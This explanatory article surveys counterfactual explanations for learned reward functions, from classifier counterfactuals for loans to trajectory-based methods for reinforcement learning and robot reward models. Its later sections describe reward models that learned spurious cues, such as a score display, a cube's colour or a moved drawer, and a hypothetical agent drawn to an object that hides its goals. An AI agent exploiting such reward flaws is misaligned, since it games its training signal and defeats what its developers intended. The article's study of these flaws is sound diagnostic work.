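# Counterfactual explanations for learned reward functions: changing inputs, states and trajectories

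## Learned reward functions and counterfactual explanations of classifiers

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give another output. Most work on such explanations concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as loan applicants or photographs into classes. A learned reward function instead gives a numerical score to what an agent (such as a robot or a game-playing program) does in a given situation, or to a whole response from a language model, and developers train the agent to earn the highest total score it can. Because the function is learned from data, its developers may not know what it rewards, and several groups have used counterfactual explanations to try to find out.

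### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal description, a Markov decision process with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P, the rewards R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. P determines which state follows an action or, in the many environments that involve chance, gives the probability of each possible next state.

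A gridworld, an environment made of cells on a grid, is the standard toy case. Here is an invented one with six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | dry floor | dry floor | dry floor |
| Bottom row | start | wet floor | charger |

A cleaning robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a grid. Its state is the cell it is in, and its actions are up, down, left and right. Entering the charger's cell gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, entering the wet cell gives −5, and entering any other cell gives −1. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a partial trajectory is a consecutive piece of that sequence. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

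To compare policies one adds up rewards over time. The discounted return from time t is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

up to the last step of the run. Take γ = 0.9. If the robot goes straight through the water, its return is −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. If it goes round by the top row, it pays 1 three times before it reaches the charger, and the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. So the best policy goes round. With γ = 0.5 the same sums come to 0 for the straight route and −0.5 for the detour, and the best policy drives through the water. The reward for each step has not changed at all. What a reward function gives an agent an incentive to do, meaning the behaviour that a policy maximising reward over time would choose, therefore depends on more than the number attached to any one step.

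### Learning a reward function from people

Someone had to choose the penalty of 5 for wet floor. That is easy enough in a world of six cells, but nobody knows how to write down such numbers for good driving or a helpful conversation, and a poor choice can lead to unwanted behaviour. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning.

Reward learning replaces the hand-written numbers with a model fitted to human behaviour or judgement. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) write this model as R_θ. It takes a state and an action and returns a number. θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. They write π_θ for a policy trained on R_θ.

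Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations by an expert, such as someone driving a car or steering a robot, and looks for a reward function that scores the expert's behaviour highly. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the variant that Wehner and colleagues use, alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to produce behaviour that the current reward function scores highly, then updates the reward function to score the demonstrations above the policy's behaviour.

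The other main source of data is comparisons, in which people look at two pieces of behaviour, or two answers from a language model, and pick the better one. A common way to fit the model is to add up R_θ over each piece, subtract the second total from the first to get Δ, and convert Δ into a predicted probability, 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), that a person prefers the first piece. If the first total is higher by 2, this probability is about 88%. Training adjusts θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

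Learning a reward function is an alternative to training a policy to copy the expert directly. Wehner and colleagues give the usual reason for preferring it, that a reward function describes the task more compactly and transfers better to new situations.

The transfer works only if the fitted reward function is the right one, and the data often don't determine which function that is. Suppose an expert steers the cleaning robot on a detour along the top row. With γ = 0.9, this is the best route under three different functions: one that gives a penalty of 5 for wet floor, one that gives a penalty of 50, and one that does not depend on water but gives a penalty of 2 for each cell of the bottom row and none for the top. If the puddle is then moved to the middle of the top row, the best route under the third function still runs along the top, through the water. No demonstration on the original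 floor could have revealed this.

A developer could print and read an entire reward function over six cells, but not one that a neural network computes from camera images. Wehner and colleagues argue that current methods do not reliably recover what people value, partly because values differ between people and change with time and context. They want tools that let developers and users check a learned reward function against their own values before relying on it. When they wrote, they knew of only one earlier attempt to interpret a deep learned reward function. Their proposal borrows from the literature on classifiers.

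### The definition for classifiers

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, addressed the legal dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to an explanation of decisions a computer makes about them. Many in the debate assumed that an explanation must describe the inside of the model. Such a description would be little use to a refused applicant, since a network may have millions of parameters. Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining how the model's decision depends on facts about the person, without describing the model's internals. They intended these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different one next time.

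Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because the variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and that it would have returned score p' if V had had the values v₁', v₂' and so on, with every other variable constant. In their example, a lender turns down a person with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Many such statements are true of any decision (an income of £1 million would also have been enough), so the ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. This idea comes from the philosophy of counterfactuals, where the "closest possible world" is the one that differs least from the actual world among those in which the supposition is true.

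To find the counterfactual they minimise a loss, a quantity that is small when the candidate is good:

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here f is the model, x the original input, x' the candidate counterfactual and y' the target output. The first term is the squared difference between the model's output for x' and the target. The second, d, is the distance between x' and x. The number λ weights the first term against the second, so a larger λ brings the output closer to the target but allows x' to move farther from x. The search adjusts the input and holds the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Wachter and colleagues solve for x', raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to y'. Because the search can get stuck, they also start it from several random points, and the different results can serve as alternative explanations.

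For d, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies across the data, and then adding up the results. A £1,000 change in income then adds little to d if incomes vary by tens of thousands of pounds.

### A refused loan, with numbers

The following lender and its figures are invented. The classifier is linear, the simplest kind, and uses two features in thousands of pounds:

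score = 0.1 × income − 0.25 × debt − 3

The lender approves anyone with a score of 0 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £6,000 scores 3 − 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so the lender refuses the loan. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.1 to the score, so if the debt stays the same, the smallest sufficient rise in income is £15,000. The counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 and all else constant.

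Paying off the whole £6,000 debt would also supply exactly 1.5 points. In pounds, this is a smaller change than raising income by £15,000. But suppose the distance function divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt. Then the rise in income measures 1.5 units and the repayment 2, so the income change is smaller. Which explanation the applicant receives therefore depends on the distance function.

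The choice of distance measure also affects how many features change. Here, minimising the sum of absolute changes alters only income, because income raises the score most per unit of distance. If the lender had squared the changes before summing them, the closest solution would have combined £9,600 more income with £2,160 less debt. Absolute distances favour fewer, larger changes than squared distances do, and these are easier to describe in a sentence.

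In the same example, with a target score of 0 and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at an income of £40,000, where the score is −0.5 and the lender still refuses. The minimum moves to £44,500 at λ = 10 and to £44,950 at λ = 100. Raising λ brings the minimum closer to the threshold but leaves it below, so whoever runs the search has to set a tolerance or a target score slightly above 0.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. For each student, they looked for the changes that would produce an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the counterfactual gave one student a grade-point average of −1.6 and another 8.4. With their scaled absolute distance, the counterfactuals left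 grade-point averages unchanged and altered exam scores instead, in one case from 48 to 32.4. For the two Black students among the five in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white. That change is worthless as advice but very useful as evidence that the model's predictions depend on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

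### What makes a counterfactual good

Later work added requirements to the two in the original loss. Gajcin and Dusparic list seven criteria in all:

- Validity: the model gives the counterfactual the desired output.
- Proximity: the counterfactual is as similar as possible to the original.
- Sparsity: it changes only a few features.
- Actionability: it leaves alone whatever the person cannot change, such as age or country of origin.
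- Closeness to the data: its combination of features resembles cases that actually occur.
- Causality: it respects the way one feature affects another.
- Recourse: it comes with a sequence of actions that would turn the original into the counterfactual.

Several of these can be added to the loss. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, restrict the search to features that the person can change, then add one penalty for the number of changes and another for straying from the training data. Wachter and colleagues had already pointed out that the mathematics used to find a helpful change to a loan application also finds changes to a photograph that are too faint for a person to notice but make a classifier label it differently. The altered image is very close to the original but outside the range of real photographs, so the data penalty guards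 against it.

The criteria conflict with each other. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran 14 methods on 18 datasets under identical conditions, and no method was best on every criterion. CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals for single cases but tended to put them where real data are sparse. PPCEF, which is built around a statistical model of the data, produced more realistic counterfactuals at a somewhat greater distance.

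Causality and recourse are harder to add as a penalty, because they concern how a person gets from x to x'. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model. Its method for linear classifiers searches over permitted changes and returns either the easiest one that flips the decision or a proof that none exists. If the invented applicant cannot reduce the debt or earn more than £40,000, the best reachable score is −0.5, and the applicant has no recourse under the lender's model.

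Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, distinguish what profile would have led to the loan from what actions would have led to that profile. The distinction matters because actions have side effects. If the applicant borrows £4,000 for a training course that raises income to £45,000, the debt is now £10,000, the score is 4.5 − 2.5 − 3 = −1, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was valid, but the obvious way of acting on it failed. Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated the variables as independent. They defended this partly on the ground that people may want to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one field need not come with a mistake in another. That is a good defence for someone checking a file, but not for an applicant who takes on debt in order to raise their income.

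The loss does not require the output to be a class. The law-school model returned a score, and Furman and colleagues tested Wachter's method on models that predict a quantity, asking for a rise of 20% of the quantity's range. Validity is then a matter of degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method missed its target by about 0.1 on average, which is half the rise requested, but it still did better overall than the only other method tested. A learned reward function also returns a number, so one could apply the loss to it without changing it. It is less obvious what should take the place of x, because an agent reaches each state only through its earlier actions. Wehner and colleagues change the actions and compare two partial trajectories.

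## Why the classifier definition does not carry over unchanged

The simplest way to explain a learned reward function is to apply the classifier definition literally, with the function's inputs as the variables and the reward as the score.

Suppose a developer has fitted a reward function for the cleaning robot. The function scores each move from four features of the cell the robot enters: the column, the row, whether the floor is wet, and the number of moves from there to the charger. For the move into the wet cell, it returns −5. The developer runs the search to find what would have made the reward −1, and the result is a dry floor with the other three features unchanged. This is a good explanation because it shows that water lowers the reward by 4 points.

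The same search can also return an impossible state. If the developer asks for a reward of 10, the smallest change may be to cut the distance to the charger from one move to none. The definition holds all other variables constant, so the column is still the middle one. These inputs place the robot both at the charger and one cell away from it, but the function still returns a number for them.

### Where a literal application fails

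When a loan is refused, the obvious target for the search is approval. For models that return a number, Wachter and colleagues chose targets with a meaning outside the model, such as an average law-school grade or a diabetes risk of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward values have no such meaning. Multiplying every reward in the robot's world by 100 multiplies the return of every policy by 100 and leaves the best policy the same, so a reward of 10 is neither high nor low in itself. Wehner and colleagues drop the target and look for an alternative whose average reward differs as much as possible from the original's, in either direction. This avoids having to pick a number, but it also removes the natural stopping point. Under the original loss, a candidate that has reached the target gains nothing by moving farther from x. Without a target, a bigger difference in average reward is always better,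 and only the other criteria keep the alternative close to the original.

The reward for a single move can also mislead a reader about incentives. With γ = 0.5, the best policy drives straight through the water. A counterfactual for the robot's first move is that it would have received −1 instead of −5 if it had gone up. This is true, but a reader would naturally conclude from it that the reward function discourages driving through water, which is false. Wehner and colleagues give two reasons for not altering single states. A reader who sees only single states can miss plans that take several steps, as in this example, and the explanation might describe states that no sequence of actions produces.

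Finally, the reader of the explanation has a different purpose. A loan applicant cannot change the model and wants to change their own situation, whereas someone who inspects a learned reward function can usually change the model. Wehner's 2023 thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, which preceded the joint paper, describes a cycle in which a person gives demonstrations, an algorithm fits a reward function to them, explanations expose a flaw, and the person gives new demonstrations aimed at that flaw. This reader has no "desired" output, because an alternative with a lower reward can expose a mistake just as well as one with a higher reward can.

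The auditor also needs to know about the function as a whole, while the applicant cares about one decision. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving a person several different counterfactuals for the same decision, since some may not be useful to them. Wehner and colleagues instead show only one alternative for each original so that the reader can see more originals, and they favour explanations that differ from those already shown.

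### Explanations of an agent's policy

Gajcin and Dusparic studied the closely related problem of adapting counterfactual explanations to agents. They wanted to explain the policy, meaning why an agent chose one action over another.

One argument for applying the classifier definition directly to agents is that the network inside a policy, like a classifier, takes many features and returns one output. This similarity has let researchers reuse general-purpose tools that measure how much each input feature contributed to an output. The first counterfactual methods for agents also kept the classifier definition, with the features of the state as the variables and the chosen action as the score.

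Gajcin and Dusparic think this leaves out too much, and illustrate why with a small gridworld. An agent must pick up a key of any colour, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. A user asks why the agent has just moved right.

An agent may act as it does because it picked up the blue key earlier and so needs the blue lock. Classifier methods treat cases as independent of each other, whereas an agent's present state results from its earlier states and actions. The reason for an action may also lie in the future, such as a lock the agent will open many moves later. A classifier makes one prediction at a time, so its explanations do not need to refer to distant events. An agent may also cross ice because it puts speed before safety, which is a fact about its objectives and not about the square in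 front of it. Finally, many classifier methods search the training set for a counterfactual, or use it to judge whether one is realistic, but an agent learns by acting and has no fixed training set.

They therefore widen both halves of the definition. They accept five kinds of cause as variables, taken from earlier work by Richard Dazeley and colleagues: features, goals, objectives, outside events and social expectations. The score can be an action, a plan or a whole policy. A passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to ask why it changed the steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it took this route. Combining the five kinds of variable with the three kinds of score gives fifteen forms of counterfactual.

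### From the policy to the reward function

Wehner points out that it is hard to judge a reward function by the policy trained on it. Explaining the policy may therefore not be enough to infer the reward function. If the cleaning robot never goes to its charger, the reward there may be too low, or training may have failed to find a policy that collects it. Retraining on better demonstrations would help only in the first case.

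The reward function therefore needs its own explanations, and several of the variables that Gajcin and Dusparic added do not apply to them. A reward function defines the goals of the agent that developers train on it, but has no goals itself.

| Variable | Example for an agent's policy | For a learned reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Features | With other features in the state, the agent would have acted differently | Still an input |
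| Goal | A taxi takes a long route because it is collecting a second passenger | No counterpart, unless the state records the current task |
| Objective | A car that put safety before speed would have braked | Part of the function itself, so changing it gives another function |
| Event | A car would have taken the shorter road if it had been open | Changes which states occur, and leaves the function the same |
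| Expectation | Under other social rules the agent would have acted differently | Part of the function, unless the state includes the rule (a speed-limit sign, say) |

In a counterfactual explanation of a policy, the action is the output that would have been different. For R_θ, the action is an input, so one can change an action, or a whole sequence of actions, and see how the reward changes.

The dependence between states remains, but in a weaker form. R_θ computes each reward from the current state and action alone, so if the state doesn't record which key the agent picked up, the key cannot affect the reward. The environment's dynamics still determine which states can follow which, and so which alternatives are feasible (able to occur through some sequence of actions), but they aren't used to calculate any individual reward.

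Whether distant events matter depends on the question. The inputs for a move fully explain why it got −5, but predicting what an agent trained on the function will do also requires the later rewards, as in the example of the robot at the puddle. An auditor needs that prediction at least as much as the explanation.

Of these differences, the missing training set applies least to learned reward functions, because they do have training data. Wehner fitted one to 1,000 expert runs. A developer could use such runs as classifier methods use their data, and reject any counterfactual too far from them. But expert runs contain few mistakes, so this rule would steer the search away from bad behaviour, which an auditor particularly wants to check. Data from human comparisons should work better because it includes behaviour that people rejected.

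### Distance in moves

Gajcin and Dusparic also revise the criteria for a good counterfactual. Their most important change is to proximity. For a classifier, researchers treat similar features as a rough sign that a person could get from the original to the counterfactual. In an environment, a state can have features similar to the original's and still be impossible to reach from it. For example, they asked for a chess position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. They used FACE, a classifier method that looks for counterfactuals connected to the original by a chain of similar real cases. The resulting position looked very similar to the original, but no sequence of legal moves led from one to the other. They conclude that proximity should include temporal distance, the number of steps between two states.

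In the robot's grid, temporal distance can differ from ordinary distance. If a wall separates the start from the wet cell, the two cells are still neighbours and their column numbers still differ by one, but the robot needs three moves to get from one to the other (up, right, down). Temporal distance also depends on direction, while the distance in the original loss is the same both ways. The robot can get from the start to the charger but not back, because entering the charger's cell ends the run.

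Temporal distance is easy to count on six cells. In a large environment, counting it exactly means searching a graph of all possible transitions, which Gajcin and Dusparic consider far too computationally demanding. They leave how to estimate it as an open problem.

Reachability also depends on the starting state. Gajcin and Dusparic want the counterfactual to be reachable from the original state, which makes sense for someone who wants to know what to do next. They note that psychologists distinguish "if you had earned more, you would have got the loan" from "if you earn more, you will get it". People who explain classifiers use the two interchangeably, but the difference matters for agents. In chess, pawns cannot move backwards, so no legal play leads from the present position to one with an advanced pawn back on its home square and the other pieces unchanged. Yet such a position could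 easily have arisen if the player had moved a different piece instead. An auditor only needs the alternative to have been reachable from some earlier state. The pairs of trajectories that Wehner and colleagues use meet this condition, because both start in the same state and then diverge.

The environment makes some of the other criteria easier to satisfy. Researchers who explain classifiers seldom know how one feature affects another, and often have to write out the causal relationships by hand. An environment already has rules that determine these relationships. If the alternative comes from taking different actions in it, features change together correctly, and anything the rules hold fixed, such as the location of a goal, does not change. The actions also supply recourse, the steps that lead to the counterfactual. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of the strategy game StarCraft, where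 the explanation for not attacking might be that the player must first build an army. For the auditor of a reward function, these steps serve as proof that the alternative could occur, rather than as advice. Wehner and colleagues leave causality, actionability and recourse out of the score they optimise because their way of producing alternatives satisfies all three.

### The same gap in algorithmic recourse

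The trouble with features that cannot change separately is not peculiar to agents. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, found it in ordinary loan decisions. In their example an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's rule is to approve if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

The applicant's total is $200,000. If only one feature may change, the applicant needs $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total, and a salary increase of $10,000 is enough.

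The calculation has three steps. The first finds the part of this applicant's savings that does not depend on salary. Savings are $25,000 and 30% of salary is $22,500, which leaves $2,500 from other sources. The second sets the salary to $85,000. The third recomputes everything that depends on salary while keeping the $2,500 fixed, so savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000 and the total is exactly $225,000. The easiest action here does not lead to the nearest counterfactual. By Karimi and colleagues' measure of effort, raising the salary takes about half as much effort as finding $5,000 more in savings, but it leads to a profile farther from the original.

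Sometimes the action suggested by the nearest counterfactual does not work at all. Their second example is a rice farm that could improve its predicted yield by moving to higher ground if everything else stayed the same. But temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the move may not change the prediction. They prove that changing exactly the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those features do not affect any others.

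To measure how much this matters, they took 50 people whom a model trained on German credit data had rated as risky. Recommendations taken directly from the nearest counterfactual required on average 39% more effort than recommendations from their own method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on their formula for effort and on causal relationships that they estimated by linear regression. They show that ignoring the relationships can add a lot of effort when those relationships hold, but not that real borrowers would have saved this much.

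Karimi and colleagues also note in their recourse survey that a recommended action that works provides an explanation, the profile it leads to, but a profile does not provide an action. Similarly, for reward functions, an alternative sequence of actions always contains altered states, but an altered state may come without actions that lead to it.

The third step of the loan calculation is easy for an agent in a simulated environment, because the developer can return the simulator to an earlier state, choose another action and let it run. Lenders have no such simulator, and Gajcin and Dusparic report a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. The first step still matters if the environment involves chance. If other drivers behave at random, for example, the alternative run may happen to draw more careful ones, and part of the difference in reward is then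 due to luck. The developer can prevent this by repeating the same random draws in both runs. Wehner avoided the problem by using a gridworld whose only randomness was in the starting layout. The developer of a robot in a real building cannot return the world to an earlier state, so they have to model the building and the people in it, which leaves them about as badly off as the lender.

Karimi and colleagues also distinguish features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score. In an agent's environment, nearly all features are like the credit score. The cleaning robot can't set its column number directly. It can only move, and a single move may change its column, the wetness of the floor under it and its distance to the charger. Karimi and colleagues left actions that change several features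 at once to later work on loans, but such actions are normal for agents.

### The case for editing inputs anyway

These arguments favour changing actions over changing features, but the literal definition is still useful for some purposes. Actions change several features at once, which makes their effect on the reward harder to interpret. A robot that goes round the puddle stays dry, but it also drives farther and arrives later, and the difference in reward does not show how much each of these contributed. Changing only "wet" to "dry" isolates the effect of water on the reward.

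An auditor can use a counterfactual that no person could bring about, as the change of race in the law-school example showed. With a reward function, however, it matters whether a state can occur at all. The reward in a state that no agent ever reaches does not affect what the best policy does, so an alarming value there may be harmless. The value may also be close to arbitrary, because no training example resembled that state.

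Which states can occur depends on where developers intend to use the reward function. If the robot cannot mop, no sequence of its actions can dry the middle cell on this floor. But a dry middle cell is ordinary on another floor, or on this one after a caretaker has mopped, and its reward will then influence the robot's route. On any floor, it is impossible for the robot to be both at the charger and one cell away from it.

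## Hand-made changes to single states

Wehner and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020). Michaud and colleagues used heat maps to guess what a reward function depended on, then tested the guess with inputs they altered by hand, some of which could never occur in the environment.

Michaud and colleagues studied the reward function rather than the policy because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. In an example they take from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor to a strange city cannot predict which turns a local driver will take to the airport, but can predict that they will get there. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap in complexity to widen as agents become more capable, since human objectives will probably not grow more complex as fast.

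### Heat maps first, edits second

They fitted every reward function by regression, training a neural network to predict the environment's true reward for transitions (single moves) from an expert policy's runs. Noisy or biased labels therefore cannot explain the flaws they found. Real reward learning has to work from human demonstrations or choices, which are noisier and often biased.

They used two methods to see which parts of an input mattered. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the reward would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It suits small grids, where each pixel is a separate feature. An occlusion map records how much the reward changes when each region of the image is blurred in turn. It works better on game screens, where a relevant object covers many neighbouring pixels. Several more elaborate methods,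 including integrated gradients and Shapley values, performed poorly in their setting.

A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the output, but not how, and earlier work on agents' policies had shown that one can infer little from it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory (2019)* altered the score displayed in the arcade game Amidar while an agent was playing. The agent's performance fell by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the saliency maps looked much the same each time. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reports that researchers still typically make such maps for one agent on a few state-action pairs and judge them by eye. Michaud and colleagues used the maps only to form hypotheses, which they tested by altering inputs.

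### A goal that disappears when the agent reaches it

Their first environment, CoinFlipGoal, is an 11 × 11 pixel greyscale image containing an agent and one goal block. The goal appears at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function takes two images as input, showing the state before and after the move. The environment's own code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. But the gradients of the learned function were far larger in the second image than in the first, so the network had to be computing the reward in some other way.

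In CoinFlipGoal, an agent standing on the goal hides it, so the goal is hidden exactly when the agent has reached it. Michaud and colleagues conjectured that the network returned 0 if the second image showed a goal anywhere and 1 if it did not. They built three transitions to test this.

| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
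| Goals in both corners, agent has just reached one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | well below 0 |

The first two results fit the conjecture, but the third does not, because a network that followed the conjectured rule would have returned 0. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network penalises visible goals rather than rewarding the absence of a goal.

This experiment also provides the best argument for probing states that cannot occur. The correct rule and the learned one agree on every state that can occur in CoinFlipGoal, so more data from that environment would not have distinguished them. Distinguishing them requires an infeasible state on which they disagree.

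A new environment, TwoGoals, then made one of the impossible states ordinary by placing a goal in each corner. There, the function learned in CoinFlipGoal returned about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly negative values elsewhere, where the true reward is 0. Reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than anything else the agent could do, and policies trained on the learned function achieved almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

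The same flaw could ruin an agent's performance in another environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned function would give the agent an incentive to go straight to this object, and the agent's true return would be 0. They did not build this environment, but the prediction follows closely from the first row of the table. The edits revealed what the function computes, but judging whether a flaw matters also requires knowing what an agent can do in the environment where the function will be used.

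### Reading the score in Atari games

They then studied two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and in Seaquest, the player steers a submarine. The true reward is 1 when the player scores a point and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives the four latest frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels.

In Breakout, blurring the ball changed the predicted reward most consistently, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits a brick. In Seaquest, blurring the score display had the most consistent effect. The results differ because of when each game updates its score display. Seaquest does so in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting changed pixels in the score, without recognising digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.

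To test this, Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen and gave the resulting frames to the same reward models. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier, which confirmed that it had relied on the score display. They recommend that anyone who tests reward learning on Atari games remove the score first, since real tasks do not display one.

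They also trained policies for 10 million steps with and without the score on screen. The table gives each policy's return on the true reward.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 |

Without the display, policies trained on the learned reward did 24% worse in Seaquest and 37% worse in Breakout. If the noise in the Seaquest reward had caused most of the damage, the larger loss should have been in Seaquest, because the reward model's output had not changed in Breakout. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse, by 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout, so a faulty reward model cannot be the whole explanation. Michaud and colleagues give one figure per condition without a measure of spread,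 so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### What an edit leaves open

Michaud and colleagues think the problem with these methods is that they treat every change in output as equally important. Rescaling all rewards does not change behaviour, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change behaviour a great deal while changing the outputs only slightly. They call their methods conservative because the methods flag many harmless differences along with the serious ones.

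That description holds only for the edits a researcher thinks of making. Without the gradient map, researchers would have had little reason to delete the goal from CoinFlipGoal, and hand-made edits won't reveal a flaw that no one suspects. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods are not guaranteed to reveal problems and could give engineers a false sense of security. Methods that automatically generate altered states reduce the guesswork, though researchers developed them to explain policies rather than reward functions.

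How far to trust a result from an impossible state depends on the form of the reward function. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling (2026)* describes a method that learns a reward function from preferences between imagined trajectories, many of which may be physically implausible. The reward function is a weighted sum of features with the same weights everywhere, so what is learned from an impossible trajectory also holds for possible ones. With a neural network, it may not hold. The result from CoinFlipGoal is convincing because the rule that explains the impossible transitions also explains the rewards in all the ordinary ones.

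### Altered observations in robotics

More recently, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used the task instruction to decide what to change. It trained reward functions for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the numbers that matter for it. During training, the algorithm makes single-feature edits by adding random noise to each unmarked number in turn, and it penalises any resulting change in the reward.

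Many of the edited states are impossible, because nine of the 19 numbers form a matrix that describes the orientation of the robot's hand, and changing one of them alone almost always produces a matrix that describes no orientation. The training still helped. On demonstrations with a real arm, each learned reward was used to choose the best of a set of trajectories, and the choice fell short of the true best by 44.8% less than with a model that received the instruction but no such training. However, the method relies on the language model to guess which numbers are relevant. Given clear instructions, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were not, and the penalty does not cover these.

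A reward function that returned the same number for every state would pass any test of this kind, so an auditor also needs edits that ought to change the reward. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) make both kinds of edit in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*. They start from camera frames of successful robot runs and label each frame by its progress, so a frame 60% of the way through gets 0.6. If they hide part of the view or recolour an object other than the target, the label stays at 0.6. If they edit the frame so that the gripper has closed on nothing or holds the wrong object, the label changes to −0.6. They then train the reward model on these labels.

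Changes of colour have exposed some of the largest failures. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of simulated runs in which a robot handled either the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The preferred run was always the one with the larger cube, which in the picking task was always red. A standard image-based model chose the preferred run in 83.3% of test pairs, but in only 16.7% when the colours were swapped. The two figures add up to 100%, as expected if the model judged by the cube's colour and ignored its size. In a pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%.

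A large blue cube is an ordinary object for a robot to encounter, unlike a grid without a goal. The proposed remedy was to attach a reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") and train the model to base its preference on that reason. With four training tasks, this raised accuracy on the swapped picking task to 96%. In a version that used object positions and other state data instead of images, policies trained in the colour-swapped environments succeeded more often with the corrected rewards than with the standard ones.

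The camera's viewpoint should not affect the reward either. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling (2026)* tests this with the same robot run seen from a second viewpoint. The total reward changed by 3.2% under the paper's model, DiTaR, and by 18.5% under an earlier one, ReWiND.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a system that lets people teach a reward function by editing the scene. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture and path, so the correction has several possible explanations. The system instead replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves an object. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, no model trained on corrections to the arm learned that only the laptop mattered, but one trained on edits to the scene did. Ngui, McBeth and Amato made the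 edits themselves and have not yet studied how ordinary users would choose them.

None of these tests predicts what an agent will do with the flaw. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its runs from camera frames. Runs that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.64, but runs that opened the upper drawer instead averaged 0.61. Luo and colleagues then returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the frames again with the robot's motion unchanged, and rescored them. Successful runs still averaged 0.61, while runs with the wrong drawer fell to 0.19, which shows that most of their reward had come from moving that drawer.

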